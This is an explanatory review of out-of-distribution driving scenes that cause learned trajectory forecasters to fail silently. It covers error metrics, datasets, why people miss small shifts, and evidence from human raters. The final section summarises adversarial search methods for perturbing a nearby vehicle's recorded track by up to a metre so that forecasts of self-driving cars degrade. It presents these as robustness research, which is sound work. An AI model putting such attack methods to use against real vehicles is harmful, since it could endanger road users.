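# Ordinary-looking driving scenes that make learned motion forecasters fail

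## Motion forecasting and what counts as a deceptive scene

Motion forecasting, also called trajectory prediction, is the task of predicting where nearby road users will be over the next few seconds from their recent positions and a map. A self-driving car (the *ego vehicle*) needs these forecasts because its safe path depends on what other people do next. For example, if a car waiting in a side road is about to pull out, the ego vehicle has to start slowing before that car moves. The forecaster is usually a model trained on recorded driving, and its forecasts tend to get worse when the road ahead differs from the recordings. Some of these differences are obvious, but others are too slight for a human driver to notice or look too routine to remark on. Researchers call a scene *deceptive*, without implying any intent to deceive, when it departs from the training data in a way that a person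 would not pick out as unusual.

### Between perception and planning

A traditional driving system is a chain of modules. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects with positions. The forecaster extends each object's track into the future, the planner chooses a path for the ego vehicle that avoids the forecast tracks, and a controller converts that path into steering and braking. Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, describe forecasting as the bridge between perception and planning and point out how much the later stages depend on it. For example, some controllers keep the car safe by solving an optimisation problem at every step with the forecasts among its inputs, and a bad forecast can leave that problem without a solution.

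Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, define motion forecasting as a function that maps observations of the last few seconds to a probability distribution over the next few seconds. The output is a distribution because the observations rarely determine what happens next. A car approaching a fork may go either way, and a single forecast down the middle would be wrong in both cases. Many forecasters therefore return several candidate paths with a confidence score for each. *TrajFlow* (2025), for example, returns six.

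The oldest forecasters extrapolate motion using the laws of physics. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024), in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that these are fast but do poorly over longer horizons because they ignore how road users react to one another. Neural networks have largely replaced them in research. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, compared four established models with 1.5 million to 27 million parameters. All four are transformers, networks that learn which parts of their input to weigh most heavily. In these models, the parts are the tracks of road users and pieces of the map.

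Many newer systems train the whole chain together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of these systems, calls a system end-to-end if its training optimises the entire mapping from inputs to a driving action or planned path, even if it keeps intermediate steps. Forecasting is often one of those steps. UniAD, a 2023 design that the survey treats as a turning point, detects, tracks, maps, forecasts and plans in one network, with all these parts trained towards the final plan. Some later designs merge forecasting and planning further. GenAD, as described in *Not All Agents Matter* (Ding, 2026), generates the motion of other vehicles and the ego vehicle's plan jointly.

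Industry has moved in a similar direction. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) describes one decoder (the part of a network that produces its outputs) that both predicts other road users' behaviour and generates trajectories for the car. In *ML at Waymo*, Tsui (2026), the company's head of machine-learning platform, also lists agent predictions and driving actions among the decoder's outputs.

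Guan and colleagues distinguish two roles that forecasting can play in an end-to-end driving system. As an *auxiliary interface*, forecasts remain visible while the car drives, so engineers can compare them with what happened. As an *auxiliary loss*, forecasting is used only in training to improve the network's internal representation of the road, and the deployed system outputs only a path for the ego vehicle. If such a system misjudges a cyclist, engineers can see the mistake only as a bad plan. Measurements of forecast error therefore apply directly to modular systems and to end-to-end systems that expose their forecasts, but only loosely to end-to-end systems that don't.

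Papers use "trajectory prediction" for two different tasks. *SD-RouteFusion* (2026) separates *ego-trajectory prediction*, which estimates the ego vehicle's path and is close to planning, from forecasting the motion of surrounding road users. In the forecasting literature, deceptive scenes concern the surrounding road users.

Even for modular systems, the usual tests are narrow. Wang and colleagues object that benchmarks usually score the forecaster in isolation, with error-free tracks in place of a real perception module's output and no way for the forecast to influence the driving. The score therefore measures how far a forecast is from the recorded motion, but not what the car would have done with that forecast.

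### Scenes and error measures

The unit of data is the *scene*, which Guo and colleagues define as a triple $S = (X, Y, M)$. Here $X$ is the recent tracks of all the road users, $Y$ is their future tracks, and $M$ is the map, which may be empty. Researchers make a scene by cutting a stretch of recorded driving at some moment. The model receives everything before the cut, along with the map, and has to predict what comes after. Its prediction can then be checked against the rest of the recording.

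Let $p_{t+\ell}$ be the true position of a road user $\ell$ steps after the cut at time $t$, let $\hat p_{t+\ell}$ be the forecast position, and let the forecast run for $L$ steps. Guo and Su give the two basic measures, average displacement error (ADE) and final displacement error (FDE), as

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\lVert \hat p_{t+\ell}-p_{t+\ell}\rVert_2, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert \hat p_{t+L}-p_{t+L}\rVert_2 .$$

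Both are distances in metres, the first averaged over the forecast and the second taken at its end. When a model offers $K$ forecasts, the convention is to score the best of them:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\mathrm{ADE}^{(k)}, \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\mathrm{FDE}^{(k)} .$$

The *miss rate* is the fraction of scenes in which no forecast comes within a set distance $\delta$ of the truth. If the distance is the one at the final position, then over $N$ scenes

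$$\mathrm{MR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\mathrm{minFDE}_K^{(i)}>\delta\right].$$

An invented example shows how these work. A car in the next lane drives straight ahead at 10 metres per second. The forecaster predicts two paths, with 80% confidence in path A, where the car drifts sideways, and 20% in path B, where it keeps its lane but moves slightly slower than it really does. Positions are in metres along and across the road.

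| Second | True position | Forecast A | Error of A | Forecast B | Error of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | (9.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 2 | (20, 0) | (20, 1.5) | 1.5 | (19, 0) | 1.0 |
| 3 | (30, 0) | (30, 3.6) | 3.6 | (28.5, 0) | 1.5 |

Forecast A has an ADE of 1.7 m and an FDE of 3.6 m; forecast B has 1.0 m and 1.5 m. So minADE is 1.0 m, minFDE is 1.5 m, and with a threshold of 2 m the scene does not count as a miss. The model did well by these metrics, but forecast A, to which it assigned the highest probability, puts the other car a full lane (about 3.5 m) away from where it ended up. If that is the ego vehicle's lane, a planner that acts on A will brake for a car that never cuts in.

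Best-of-$K$ scores hide this kind of error. The Brier-FDE, which Navarro and colleagues also report, partly remedies this by adding $(1-p)^2$ to minFDE, where $p$ is the confidence given to the best forecast. Here it comes to $1.5 + 0.8^2 = 2.14$. None of these measures accounts for the direction of an error, though an error of 3.6 m along the lane may be harmless where the same error across it would not be.

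Wayformer had the lowest displacement error of the four transformers Navarro and colleagues tested. On scenes much like its training data, it reached a minADE of about 0.9 m and a minFDE of 2.3 m over six forecasts, but it still missed in roughly 40% of those scenes.

### The datasets

Most of the evidence on deceptive scenes comes from six datasets of recorded driving. For the first three, the table gives the frame counts that Guo and colleagues used, converted to seconds at the usual sampling rates. The other rows give each dataset's standard forecasting task.

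| Dataset | Setting | History | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | Dense city traffic, Beijing | 6 frames (3 s) | 6 frames (3 s) |
| NGSIM | Two US highways, US-101 and I-80 | 15 frames (3 s) | 25 frames (5 s) |
| nuScenes | City traffic, Boston and Singapore | 4 frames (2 s) | 12 frames (6 s) |
| Argoverse | US cities | 2 s (first release), 5 s (second) | 3 s (first release), 6 s (second) |
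| Waymo Open Motion | US cities and suburbs | 1 s | 8 s |
| Shifts | Cities in Russia, Israel and the United States | 5 s | 5 s |

Errors from different rows can't be compared directly. A final error after eight seconds will nearly always exceed one after three, because small mistakes in speed and heading grow with time. The scoring rules also differ. According to *TrajFlow*, the Waymo benchmark has one task that scores up to eight road users in a scene separately and another that scores two interacting road users together, while Guo and colleagues score one target vehicle per scene. The safest comparison is between normal and changed versions of the same scenes, within one dataset and one task.

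### Out-of-distribution and deceptive

A scene is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the scenes used to train the model. This definition is easier to apply to a collection of scenes than to a single one, since one recording of a busy junction could have come from either distribution. Researchers usually create the difference deliberately by altering recorded scenes, keeping one kind of scene out of training, or testing the model in a city absent from its training data. Guo and colleagues use the term more loosely, to include scenes that the training data contain but represent poorly. They observe that public datasets contain many straight lanes and highways but few traffic circles and complex intersections. The effect on the model is similar because it has had little to learn from in either case.

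A large error does not show that a scene was OOD. *DONUT* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 scenes in which even the best prediction from its forecaster ended more than 5 m from the truth. The forecasts were too slow in 27% of the scenes, too fast in 19%, and missed a turn in another 19%. Rare events, such as vehicles leaving the road or manoeuvring illegally, occurred in 27%. The check did not include a comparison with the training data, and a model can easily misjudge a car's speed even in traffic that is common in that data.

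Guo and colleagues call out-of-distribution (OOD) scenes deceptive when they are "not easily identifiable by human intuition". They consider sudden acceleration and rapid changes across several lanes easy to identify, because an observer immediately sees that the motion is unusual. In a deceptive scene, the motion of the surrounding vehicles stays within its normal variation. The researchers enforce this with physical limits on the motion, but report no test of whether people can tell deceptive scenes from normal ones.

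Human surprise and model failure are separate matters, so there are four combinations.

| | The model handles it | The model mishandles it |
|---|---|---|
| **Odd to a person** | A vehicle is on fire ahead; the system chooses another route or turns round | A vehicle leaves the road or makes an illegal manoeuvre, and the forecast keeps it in its lane |
| **Ordinary to a person** | A car follows a straight lane at steady speed, and the forecast matches | A car edges sideways to avoid debris; the forecast sends it into the ego vehicle's lane |

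The evidence for the four examples varies in strength. Waymo uses the burning vehicle to illustrate what its system can do in an extremely rare scenario, where the lanes may be clear but the sensible choice is to stay away; it is not reporting a particular drive. *DONUT* found events like the one in the upper right cell among the poor forecasts it examined. The debris case comes from an illustration by Guo and colleagues. In their version, the ego vehicle goes on to brake hard for a lane change that is not happening, and the car behind runs into it.

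The lower right cell contains the deceptive scenes that cause harm, but it also contains forecasting errors on familiar traffic. A scene there is a deceptive OOD scene only if it also differs from the training data, which requires separate evidence. The definition also does not require the forecaster to fail. A forecaster may handle an unfamiliar scene that looks ordinary to people well, and a fair test must be able to show that.

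### Two meanings of "deceptive"

The literature uses "deceptive" for two different kinds of scene. In the first, a vehicle's recorded positions are shifted by some tens of centimetres, which is too little for a person looking at the scene to notice. The second is a fully visible scene that a person finds routine but that the training data lacked, such as an intricate junction that would not seem strange even to a driver meeting it for the first time.

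Guo and colleagues motivate their work with the second meaning but test the first. Their opening example is an autonomous vehicle moving from straight lanes, which are overrepresented in its training data, to a complex intersection, which is underrepresented. Their experiments instead take recorded scenes and alter a single time frame of one vehicle's history, using a method other researchers had devised for attacking forecasters. This raised the average displacement error by 148.8% on average. Guo and Su do the same two years later. Their introduction gives the example of a snow-covered intersection, where the road has less grip and nearby drivers behave differently, but their test scenes are recorded tracks shifted by about half a metre on average and at most one metre at any point.

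Guo and Su argue that their perturbations model the observable effect of real hazards, such as snow, sensor failures and emergency vehicles cutting in, which change road users' movements while the scene stays plausible. The argument has some merit, since a forecaster that works from tracks receives any such hazard as a change in positions. But snow would alter the movements of every vehicle at once and over many seconds, and it would alter future movements as well as past ones. A perturbation built to degrade a forecast is also a poor sample of the effects of snow or debris, which don't favor the displacements that cause the largest forecasting errors.

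Both papers test two neural forecasters, GRIP++ and FQA. According to Guo and colleagues, FQA takes only the locations of road users as input, and GRIP++ also takes their headings. Neither receives a map, so an unfamiliar junction could affect their predictions only through how vehicles move in it. Testing them can therefore reveal little about how a forecaster that uses maps handles an unfamiliar road layout.

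Evidence that a scene is deceptive in one sense is therefore not evidence that it is deceptive in the other. Large errors after tiny edits show that a forecaster is sensitive to its input, but not how often real traffic produces such inputs. Large errors at a new kind of junction show a gap in the training data, and collecting more junctions might close that gap without making the forecaster less sensitive to small displacements.

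### Silent failure

A wrong forecast does less damage if something warns the planner, because the car can then leave more room, slow down, or hand control to a person. A *silent failure* is a forecast that is badly wrong but looks plausible and comes with no rise in the model's reported uncertainty. Guo and Su, citing a general survey of OOD detection, describe such failures as common under distribution shift, with accuracy collapsing while the forecast path remains spatially coherent and the uncertainty doesn't change. They did not measure how often forecasters fail silently, and their experiments could hardly have done so, because GRIP++ and FQA each return a single path rather than several with confidence scores.

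When a model does report confidence, its scores need careful interpretation. *TrajFlow* normalises the scores it displays beside its six paths, so they rank the paths against one another. If all six paths are wrong, the scores cannot all fall; they can only become more equal. A model may therefore give one path 80% as easily when all its paths are poor as when that path is nearly perfect.

The displacement error of a three-second forecast would reveal the failure, but it cannot be computed until the three seconds have passed. By then, an ego vehicle moving at 10 metres per second has covered 30 metres. A monitor can still track the errors of earlier forecasts as they become available, which is how the detectors in both papers work.

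## Why people do not notice some shifts

When a forecaster fails silently, the planner gets no warning, but a safety driver watching the road might still notice that something has changed. In a deceptive scene, the driver sees nothing wrong. There are four likely reasons. The change may be too small to notice, it may be a rare combination of familiar things, it may affect a cue that people ignore, or it may be in what road users do next rather than in the scene itself.

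### Unusual relative to what

Whether a scene is unusual for a model depends on the model's training data. Under one definition, an input $x$ is unusual when $p_{\text{train}}(x)$, the density of training scenes around it, falls below some threshold. The same roundabout is then ordinary for a model trained in British towns but unusual for one trained on US highways, so people can't tell from a picture of the roundabout whether it is unusual for the model in the car.

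People judge a scene mostly by its meaning. A driver recognises what the road users are doing, roughly checks that it is physically possible, and ignores the rest. The description "a van is keeping its lane behind a lorry" fits many scenes with different speeds, gaps and positions in the lane, none of which will alarm a driver. The forecaster's input is coordinates, so its forecasts can differ greatly between two scenes that a person would describe in the same words.

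The two standards can also disagree in the other direction. *AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for altering recorded tracks so that forecasters fail while the tracks remain drivable. It also reports accelerations above 20 m/s² in nuScenes, about twice the figure it gives for a top sports car. A person would be astonished to see a car accelerate like that, but a model trained on nuScenes has such tracks in its training data. The cars presumably did not accelerate that hard. The dataset gives two positions a second, and Cao and colleagues point out that accelerations estimated from such sparse positions are inaccurate.

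### Offsets too small to register

A car 1.8 m wide has about 85 cm to spare on either side in a 3.5 m lane. If it moves 20 cm to the left, it is still keeping its lane, and drivers wander by about that much anyway. The offset is large enough to see. From 30 m behind, it spans almost 0.4 degrees, more than twenty times the finest detail that normal eyesight can resolve. People probably overlook it because it doesn't change how they would describe the scene, and because it appears in a single frame, which represents half a second of driving or less.

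A simple forecaster can turn this offset into a large error. As an illustration, take one that calculates a vehicle's velocity from its last two positions, $p_{-1}$ and $p_0$, recorded $\Delta t$ apart, and assumes that the velocity stays constant. Its forecast for time $t$ is

$$\hat p(t) = p_0 + \frac{p_0 - p_{-1}}{\Delta t}\,t .$$

Now displace the last position by $d$. This moves the starting point by $d$ and adds $d/\Delta t$ to the velocity. If the vehicle really continues along its original line at constant velocity, the forecast would have been perfect without the displacement, and the error after time $T$ is

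$$e(T) = d\left(1+\frac{T}{\Delta t}\right).$$

With $d = 0.2$ m and $\Delta t = 0.5$ s, the error is 0.4 m at the first forecast frame and grows by 0.2 m with each later frame. At $T = 3$ s it reaches 1.4 m (the FDE), and the ADE over the six frames is 0.9 m. If the offset is sideways, the forecast car by then extends more than half a metre into the next lane.

A higher frame rate also makes the error larger, because the same offset over a shorter time implies a faster sideways movement. But a real car would have to swerve harder to produce that offset. If it was on its line in two consecutive frames, it needs a sideways acceleration of at least $d/\Delta t^2$ at some moment to be $d$ away in the frame after. The next table gives these quantities for a 20 cm offset, using the constant-velocity forecaster and the frame settings of three datasets.

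| Settings | Frame interval | Forecast | ADE | FDE | Least sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ApolloScape | 0.5 s | 3 s | 0.9 m | 1.4 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| nuScenes | 0.5 s | 6 s | 1.5 m | 2.6 m | 0.8 m/s² |
| NGSIM | 0.2 s | 5 s | 2.8 m | 5.2 m | 5.0 m/s² |

Whether an offset is plausible depends on the acceleration it implies as well as its size in centimetres. An acceleration of 0.8 m/s² produces a gentle drift, while 5 m/s² produces an emergency swerve. At NGSIM's frame rate, a 20 cm jump in one frame is therefore more likely to be a measurement error than a movement, and a simple check on acceleration could flag it.

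Learned models may do better than the constant-velocity forecaster because they use the whole history, which reduces the effect of an error in any one position. For example, if a forecaster fits a straight line to all six positions of an ApolloScape history, displacing the last one by 20 cm moves the three-second forecast by less than 0.3 m, compared with 1.4 m for the constant-velocity forecaster. A map may also help, because a model that has learned that vehicles usually stay near the middle of their lanes may give less weight to a small offset.

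Lane changes begin with a small sideways movement, which a network has to distinguish from ordinary drift at some threshold. An offset that crosses this threshold can switch the forecast to the next lane, an error of about 3.5 m. Altering one car's history can also change the forecast for another car. In an illustration by Cao and colleagues, the second car's forecast changes from a right turn to a left turn.

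Their measurements, like the worked example, show that the latest frame is important. They attacked AgentFormer, a transformer that also received the map in this test, with displacements of up to about a metre. Altering the history while keeping the vehicle's final state fixed raised ADE from 1.83 m to 2.23 m. Allowing the final state to change as well raised it to 3.39 m.

### Familiar elements in a rare combination

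Suppose 5% of training scenes contain a tram, 5% contain a cyclist passing a parked van, and 5% take place at a junction of five roads. If these occur independently, all three appear together in 0.0125% of scenes, or about 12 in a training set of 100,000. Many other combinations will be missing.

A driver does not need to have seen the combination before, because they know that trams stay on their rails and that the cyclist will move out around the van, and they can combine these facts at any junction. When asked whether the scene is unusual, the driver will probably think of the tram, the cyclist and the junction separately, and each is familiar. A network may learn to combine elements in this way, but training does little to teach this, since 12 scenes in 100,000 barely affect the average error that training minimizes.

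Automatic checks can also miss such combinations. For example, half the scenes in a training set might show a bus in the bus lane and half a car in the ordinary lane. In the new data, half might show a car in the bus lane, which some cities allow outside rush hour, and half a bus in the ordinary lane. Buses are equally common in both sets, as are vehicles in the bus lane, so a check that counts one feature at a time gives the same result for each, even though the sets share no combination of vehicle and lane. Detecting the difference requires checking pairs of features, and with more features the number of possible combinations soon exceeds the number of recorded scenes. Researchers can create this kind of shift deliberately by keeping a combination out of the training data while leaving its elements in.

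### Cues that people ignore

In the bus lane example, a forecaster may have learned that any vehicle in the bus lane will pull in at the next stop. This works as long as only buses use the lane. A link that holds in the training data but breaks elsewhere is a *spurious correlation*. People look at the vehicle rather than the lane to decide whether it will stop at the bus stop, so they have no reason to notice when the link breaks.

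In *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021) describe a shift that people would probably not notice. They bent the road ahead of the vehicle in recorded Argoverse scenes and slowed the vehicle where the curve required it. For more than 60% of the scenes, they found a bend that made leading forecasters predict a path off the road. A simple rule-based program that followed the middle of the lane stayed on the road every time, so the scenes still contained the information a forecaster needed.

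Bahari and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to rely on the vehicle's track instead of the road. They observed that in most training samples, the recent track already indicated much of the future path. For example, a car that will be halfway round a bend in two seconds has usually started to turn. The altered roads remove this clue because the bend begins only after the recorded track ends. A driver looks at the road anyway and sees an ordinary bend. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis and leave testing it to future work. They found that extra training on bent roads reduced the failures, which fits the hypothesis, but extra training on difficult scenes might help whatever the cause.

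Other road users can also provide cues that people ignore. *CausalAgents* (2022) had five people per scene mark every road user that influenced the self-driving car, including doubtful cases. The benchmark calls the unmarked ones *non-causal agents*; a plainer name is *background agents*. Researchers delete them from the recordings to see whether a forecaster depends on them. People do not always agree on which road users matter. All five labellers agreed on most of the marked road users, but 24% were marked by only one person, probably in part because the instructions said to include doubtful cases.

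*Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) criticises the labels for omitting indirect influence. For example, a car that brakes far ahead may seem irrelevant, but the lorry between it and the ego vehicle will soon have to brake too. A model can therefore be right to rely on some cues that people ignore.

One possible remedy is to train models to use cues that stay reliable when conditions change. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) proposes learning features that deceive a statistical detector into finding no shift within the training data. The idea is that a spurious cue will tend to vary over the course of the training data, while a sound one stays stable. This would be little help if buses had the bus lane to themselves throughout the recordings, because that cue would also look stable. Majumdar tested the method on numerical problems and a simulated robot, and its value for motion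 forecasting is unknown.

### The same scene followed by different behaviour

In the last case, nothing in the scene reveals the shift. Suppose a car is waiting in a side road while the ego vehicle approaches, with a gap of five seconds between them. In this position, 20% of drivers pull out in city A and 70% do in city B. A forecaster trained in city A assigns an 80% probability to the car staying where it is. In city B it receives the same input and so makes the same forecast, but the car stays only 30% of the time.

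Let $x$ be what the forecaster receives and $y$ what the road users do next. Their joint distribution is

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x).$$

The first factor, $p(x)$, describes how often each scene occurs, and the second, $p(y\mid x)$, describes what follows it. Machine-learning researchers call a change in the first a *covariate shift* and a change in the second a *concept shift*. The offsets, rare combinations and ignored cues all change $p(x)$, so a good enough check of the inputs could find them, but the two cities differ in $p(y\mid x)$.

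No check that uses only the inputs can detect a change in $p(y\mid x)$ alone. Such a check looks at some number of independent scenes $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and raises an alarm with a probability $a(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ that depends on them. Overall, the probability of an alarm is

$$P(\text{alarm}) = \int a(x_1,\dots,x_n)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i)\;dx_1\cdots dx_n .$$

The outcomes do not appear in this formula because their probabilities add up to one for every scene. If $p(y\mid x)$ changes to $q(y\mid x)$ while $p(x)$ stays the same, the integral therefore does not change, and the check raises an alarm exactly as often as before. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random changed case above a random unchanged one, is 50%, the same as for guessing. Using more scenes or a more powerful detector would not improve this.

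This also applies to the forecaster's own uncertainty, which is calculated from $x$, and to a person who sees only $x$. But a person at the roadside usually sees more. They may notice that the driver in the side road is looking the other way, or that the front wheels have begun to turn, while many forecasters receive only positions and headings. So a person can occasionally notice a change in behaviour that no check on the forecaster's inputs could find.

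The proof also requires $p(x)$ to stay exactly the same, which rarely lasts in continuous driving. A car's next move soon becomes part of its recorded history, so the $y$ of one moment is part of the $x$ a few seconds later. Scenes with a car halfway out of a side road will be more common in city B, and an input check that runs for long enough may detect this, but it would not have warned of the first car that pulled out. A monitor that compares forecasts with outcomes can detect the shift even if $p(x)$ stays the same, because it uses $y$, but it has to wait for $y$ to happen.

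### Scene statistics and periods of high error

In *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo and Su (2025) compared forecast errors with what was visible in the scene. The errors of two forecasters, GRIP++ and FQA, fell into a low group and a high group, and switched between the two during a recording. For one sequence, Guo and Su plotted the number of road users, their average and maximum speeds, and small images of the map, and marked the frames where the errors switched groups. The counts and speeds barely changed at these frames, and each map image looked much like the ones next to it.

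This suggests that scene statistics such as counts and speeds are poor cues to these switches. A monitor that became more cautious in crowded or fast traffic would have missed them. But the evidence is one illustrative sequence, and the paper does not measure how well these statistics predict the errors across its three datasets. The map images also run from a straight lane into a left turn. The turn arrives gradually, so neighbouring images look alike, but a driver would know that the road was turning.

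Guo and Su's definition of a switch makes it more likely that a switch will occur without a change in the scene. They assign each frame to the low-error or high-error group using only the error in that frame, so a chance rise in error counts as a switch even if the scene stays the same. They also fitted the two groups to in-distribution data, so a switch to the high-error group means that the forecaster does worse for a while in ordinary driving, without a distribution shift.

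Nobody tested drivers in this work. A driver also sees brake lights, indicators and the gaps between vehicles, which a count of road users or an average speed does not include. People might predict when a forecast is about to go wrong much better than one could from the statistics, or no better at all.

### Evidence from human raters

Papers that alter driving data often claim that people would not notice the changes. In the three examples here, the researchers made that judgement themselves. Guo and colleagues describe their perturbations as "often imperceptible to human observers". *DTP-Attack* (2026), which also alters tracks, calls its changes "barely perceptible". *Off the Rails* (2026), which attacks a planner by changing pixels in its camera images, calls the changes imperceptible on the grounds that the original and altered images look nearly identical.

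People may notice the perturbations that Guo and colleagues used, which come from *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). That paper searches for displacements that make the forecast as bad as possible. When Cao and colleagues applied this search to nuScenes, between 9% and 14% of the altered tracks broke the limits on how sharply a vehicle can turn. One vehicle that had been driving straight now swerved left. After they corrected the limits, no tracks broke them, but the attack had almost no effect, raising AgentFormer's average displacement error (ADE) only from 1.83 m to 1.88 m.

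Other researchers have found the same problem. *SA-Attack* (2024) describes its altered tracks as more realistic than the search method's. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) reports that keeping tracks realistic and drivable can greatly reduce the error they cause, and that simple filters could catch the unrealistic ones. The trade-off is not absolute, since Cao and colleagues' method stayed within the limits and still raised ADE to 3.39 m. All of this is indirect evidence about people, who may well overlook a turn slightly too sharp for a real car.

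Cao and colleagues also ran what appears to be the only study in which people rated altered inputs to a forecaster. They showed 50 altered tracks, drawn on a map with lanes and crosswalks, to five people with driving licences. On average, the raters judged 2.2 of the tracks (4.4%) to break traffic rules. This does not show that the other tracks looked normal, because a car can move very strangely within its lane without breaking any rules. The paper also gives no ratings of unaltered tracks, so it is unknown how many of those the same people would have judged to break the rules.

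*Illusory Attacks* (2022), a study outside driving, had ten people judge recordings of two simulated balancing tasks. The researchers had tampered with some of the recordings. Participants marked 34% of the untouched recordings as false, and 32% of those altered by one kind of tampering. Without the figure for untouched recordings, 32% would have looked like a fair rate of detection. For another kind of tampering the figure was 83%, so people can spot some alterations easily. With only ten participants, however, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the 34% and 32% rates.

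For traffic, *PiP* (2020) comes closest to this design. Its 25 participants compared pairs of eight-second clips that began with the same three seconds of recorded traffic. One clip continued with the recording. In the other, simulated clip, the surrounding vehicles followed the paths a forecaster had predicted for a different manoeuvre by the ego vehicle. The participants picked the simulated clip as the unreasonable one in 261 of 500 comparisons (52.2%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points), so they may have been guessing. Forecast motion can apparently look as reasonable as real motion, which helps explain why a bad forecast may not stand out. But the researchers did not alter the recorded history or select forecasts that were badly wrong.

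People do notice some odd motion. In *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), 51 participants rated the realism of 12 clips in which a vehicle met a pedestrian, and vehicles driven by the autopilot of CARLA, a driving simulator, scored lower than the others. These scores come from 44 participants, because the researchers excluded seven whose answers seemed inattentive or biased. This may make the group look more perceptive than people in general. In *From Particles to Perils* (2026), 30 experienced drivers similarly rated how realistically the surrounding vehicles moved. *SafeMVDrive* (2025) had 22 people choose between driving videos based on visual quality, which has little to do with how the vehicles move.

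A realistic scene can also seem unusual, as a photograph of a car on fire does. To show that their altered roads were realistic, Bahari and colleagues searched street maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for similar places, rather than using raters. They found real locations where the forecaster also failed, which is good evidence that such roads exist. People who drive on them every day presumably find them routine, but nobody surveyed those drivers.

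The claim that people cannot perceive deceptive shifts is therefore mostly untested. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by showing drivers pairs of scenes, one altered and one not, from the driver's viewpoint and at normal speed, and asking which seemed odd. They could then compare the answers with the forecaster's errors on the same scenes. The main difficulty would be collecting enough judgements, since researchers would need nearly 800 comparisons to reliably distinguish drivers who are right 55% of the time from drivers who are guessing.

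## Tests that slightly alter a vehicle's recorded path

To test how much a small shift in a vehicle's track can worsen a forecast, researchers take a recorded scene, move one neighbouring vehicle's recent positions by up to about a metre, and run the forecaster again. They leave the rest of the scene unchanged, so any change in the forecast comes from the shift. In most of these tests, researchers search for the shift that worsens the forecast most, so the results show how badly a forecaster can fail within set limits rather than how badly it fails in ordinary traffic.

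### The search for the worst track

Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced the method in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They had a deliberate attack in mind, in which someone drives near a self-driving car along a precomputed path so that the car misjudges where they are going. Let $H$ be the recorded history of the attacker's vehicle, $\Delta$ the offsets added to its positions, $P(H+\Delta)$ the forecast made from the altered history, and $F$ the recorded future. The search looks for

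$$\max_{\Delta}\; f\big(P(H+\Delta),\,F\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H+\Delta\in C,$$

where $f$ is a measure of forecast error and $C$ is the set of tracks that respect the limits. The measure can be ADE, FDE, or the average deviation to the left, to the right, ahead or behind. To make the ego vehicle expect a lane change to the left, for example, the search maximises the leftward deviation.

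Each position on the recorded path may move by at most 1 m, which keeps a 1.7 m wide car inside a 3.7 m lane if it started in the middle. The altered path's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of their averages in the dataset. If an altered path breaks either limit, the program multiplies all its offsets by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that brings the whole path within both.

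The search starts from random offsets and improves them over up to 100 rounds. The *white-box* version uses the forecaster's gradients, which indicate how the error would change if each position moved slightly. The *black-box* version uses only the forecasts. It keeps ten candidate sets of offsets and moves them towards the best ones found so far. The two versions did about equally well on ApolloScape, so an attacker would not need to know how the model works internally.

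The limits apply to each value separately and don't restrict the order of the values. A car that brakes gently, accelerates gently and brakes again within three seconds passes every check, although few drivers do this. Zhang and colleagues found that acceleration changed often in their altered tracks but rarely in normal ones.

### Results on forecasters from 2019 and 2020

The first tests covered three forecasters, GRIP++, FQA and Trajectron++, with 100 scenes from each of three datasets. Trajectron++ predicts several paths, and the researchers scored the one with the highest predicted probability. It can also use a map, but of the three datasets, only nuScenes includes one.

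| Forecaster | Dataset | ADE, normal (m) | ADE, altered (m) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIP++ | ApolloScape | 1.97 | 7.14 | 262% |
| GRIP++ | NGSIM | 7.29 | 9.24 | 27% |
| GRIP++ | nuScenes | 5.46 | 8.32 | 52% |
| FQA | ApolloScape | 2.37 | 5.64 | 138% |
| FQA | NGSIM | 5.44 | 7.05 | 30% |
| FQA | nuScenes | 5.28 | 7.83 | 48% |
| Trajectron++ | ApolloScape | 1.31 | 7.11 | 443% |
| Trajectron++ | NGSIM | 2.31 | 9.64 | 317% |
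| Trajectron++ | nuScenes | 5.31 | 8.73 | 64% |
| Trajectron++ with map | nuScenes | 2.69 | 6.81 | 153% |

Zhang and colleagues give average rises of 167% for ADE and 150% for FDE. The rows in their table average 153% and 134%, possibly because they are labeled as black-box search results while the text discusses the white-box search. Both sets of averages depend heavily on the forecasters that were accurate to begin with. Trajectron++, for example, has the largest percentage rise on ApolloScape partly because its normal error there is only 1.31 m. The median rise in ADE is about 100%.

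On ApolloScape, the white-box search raised ADE by 239% with offsets of up to 1 m, and by 86% when offsets were limited to 20 cm. When one altered track had to worsen every forecast over three seconds, the ADE increase fell from 239% to 142%, and the average sideways deviation fell from 2.49 m to 0.95 m.

The researchers then removed half or all of the other road users from the ApolloScape scenes and repeated the search. The errors hardly changed, so these forecasts, when under attack, depended mainly on the altered vehicle's own track.

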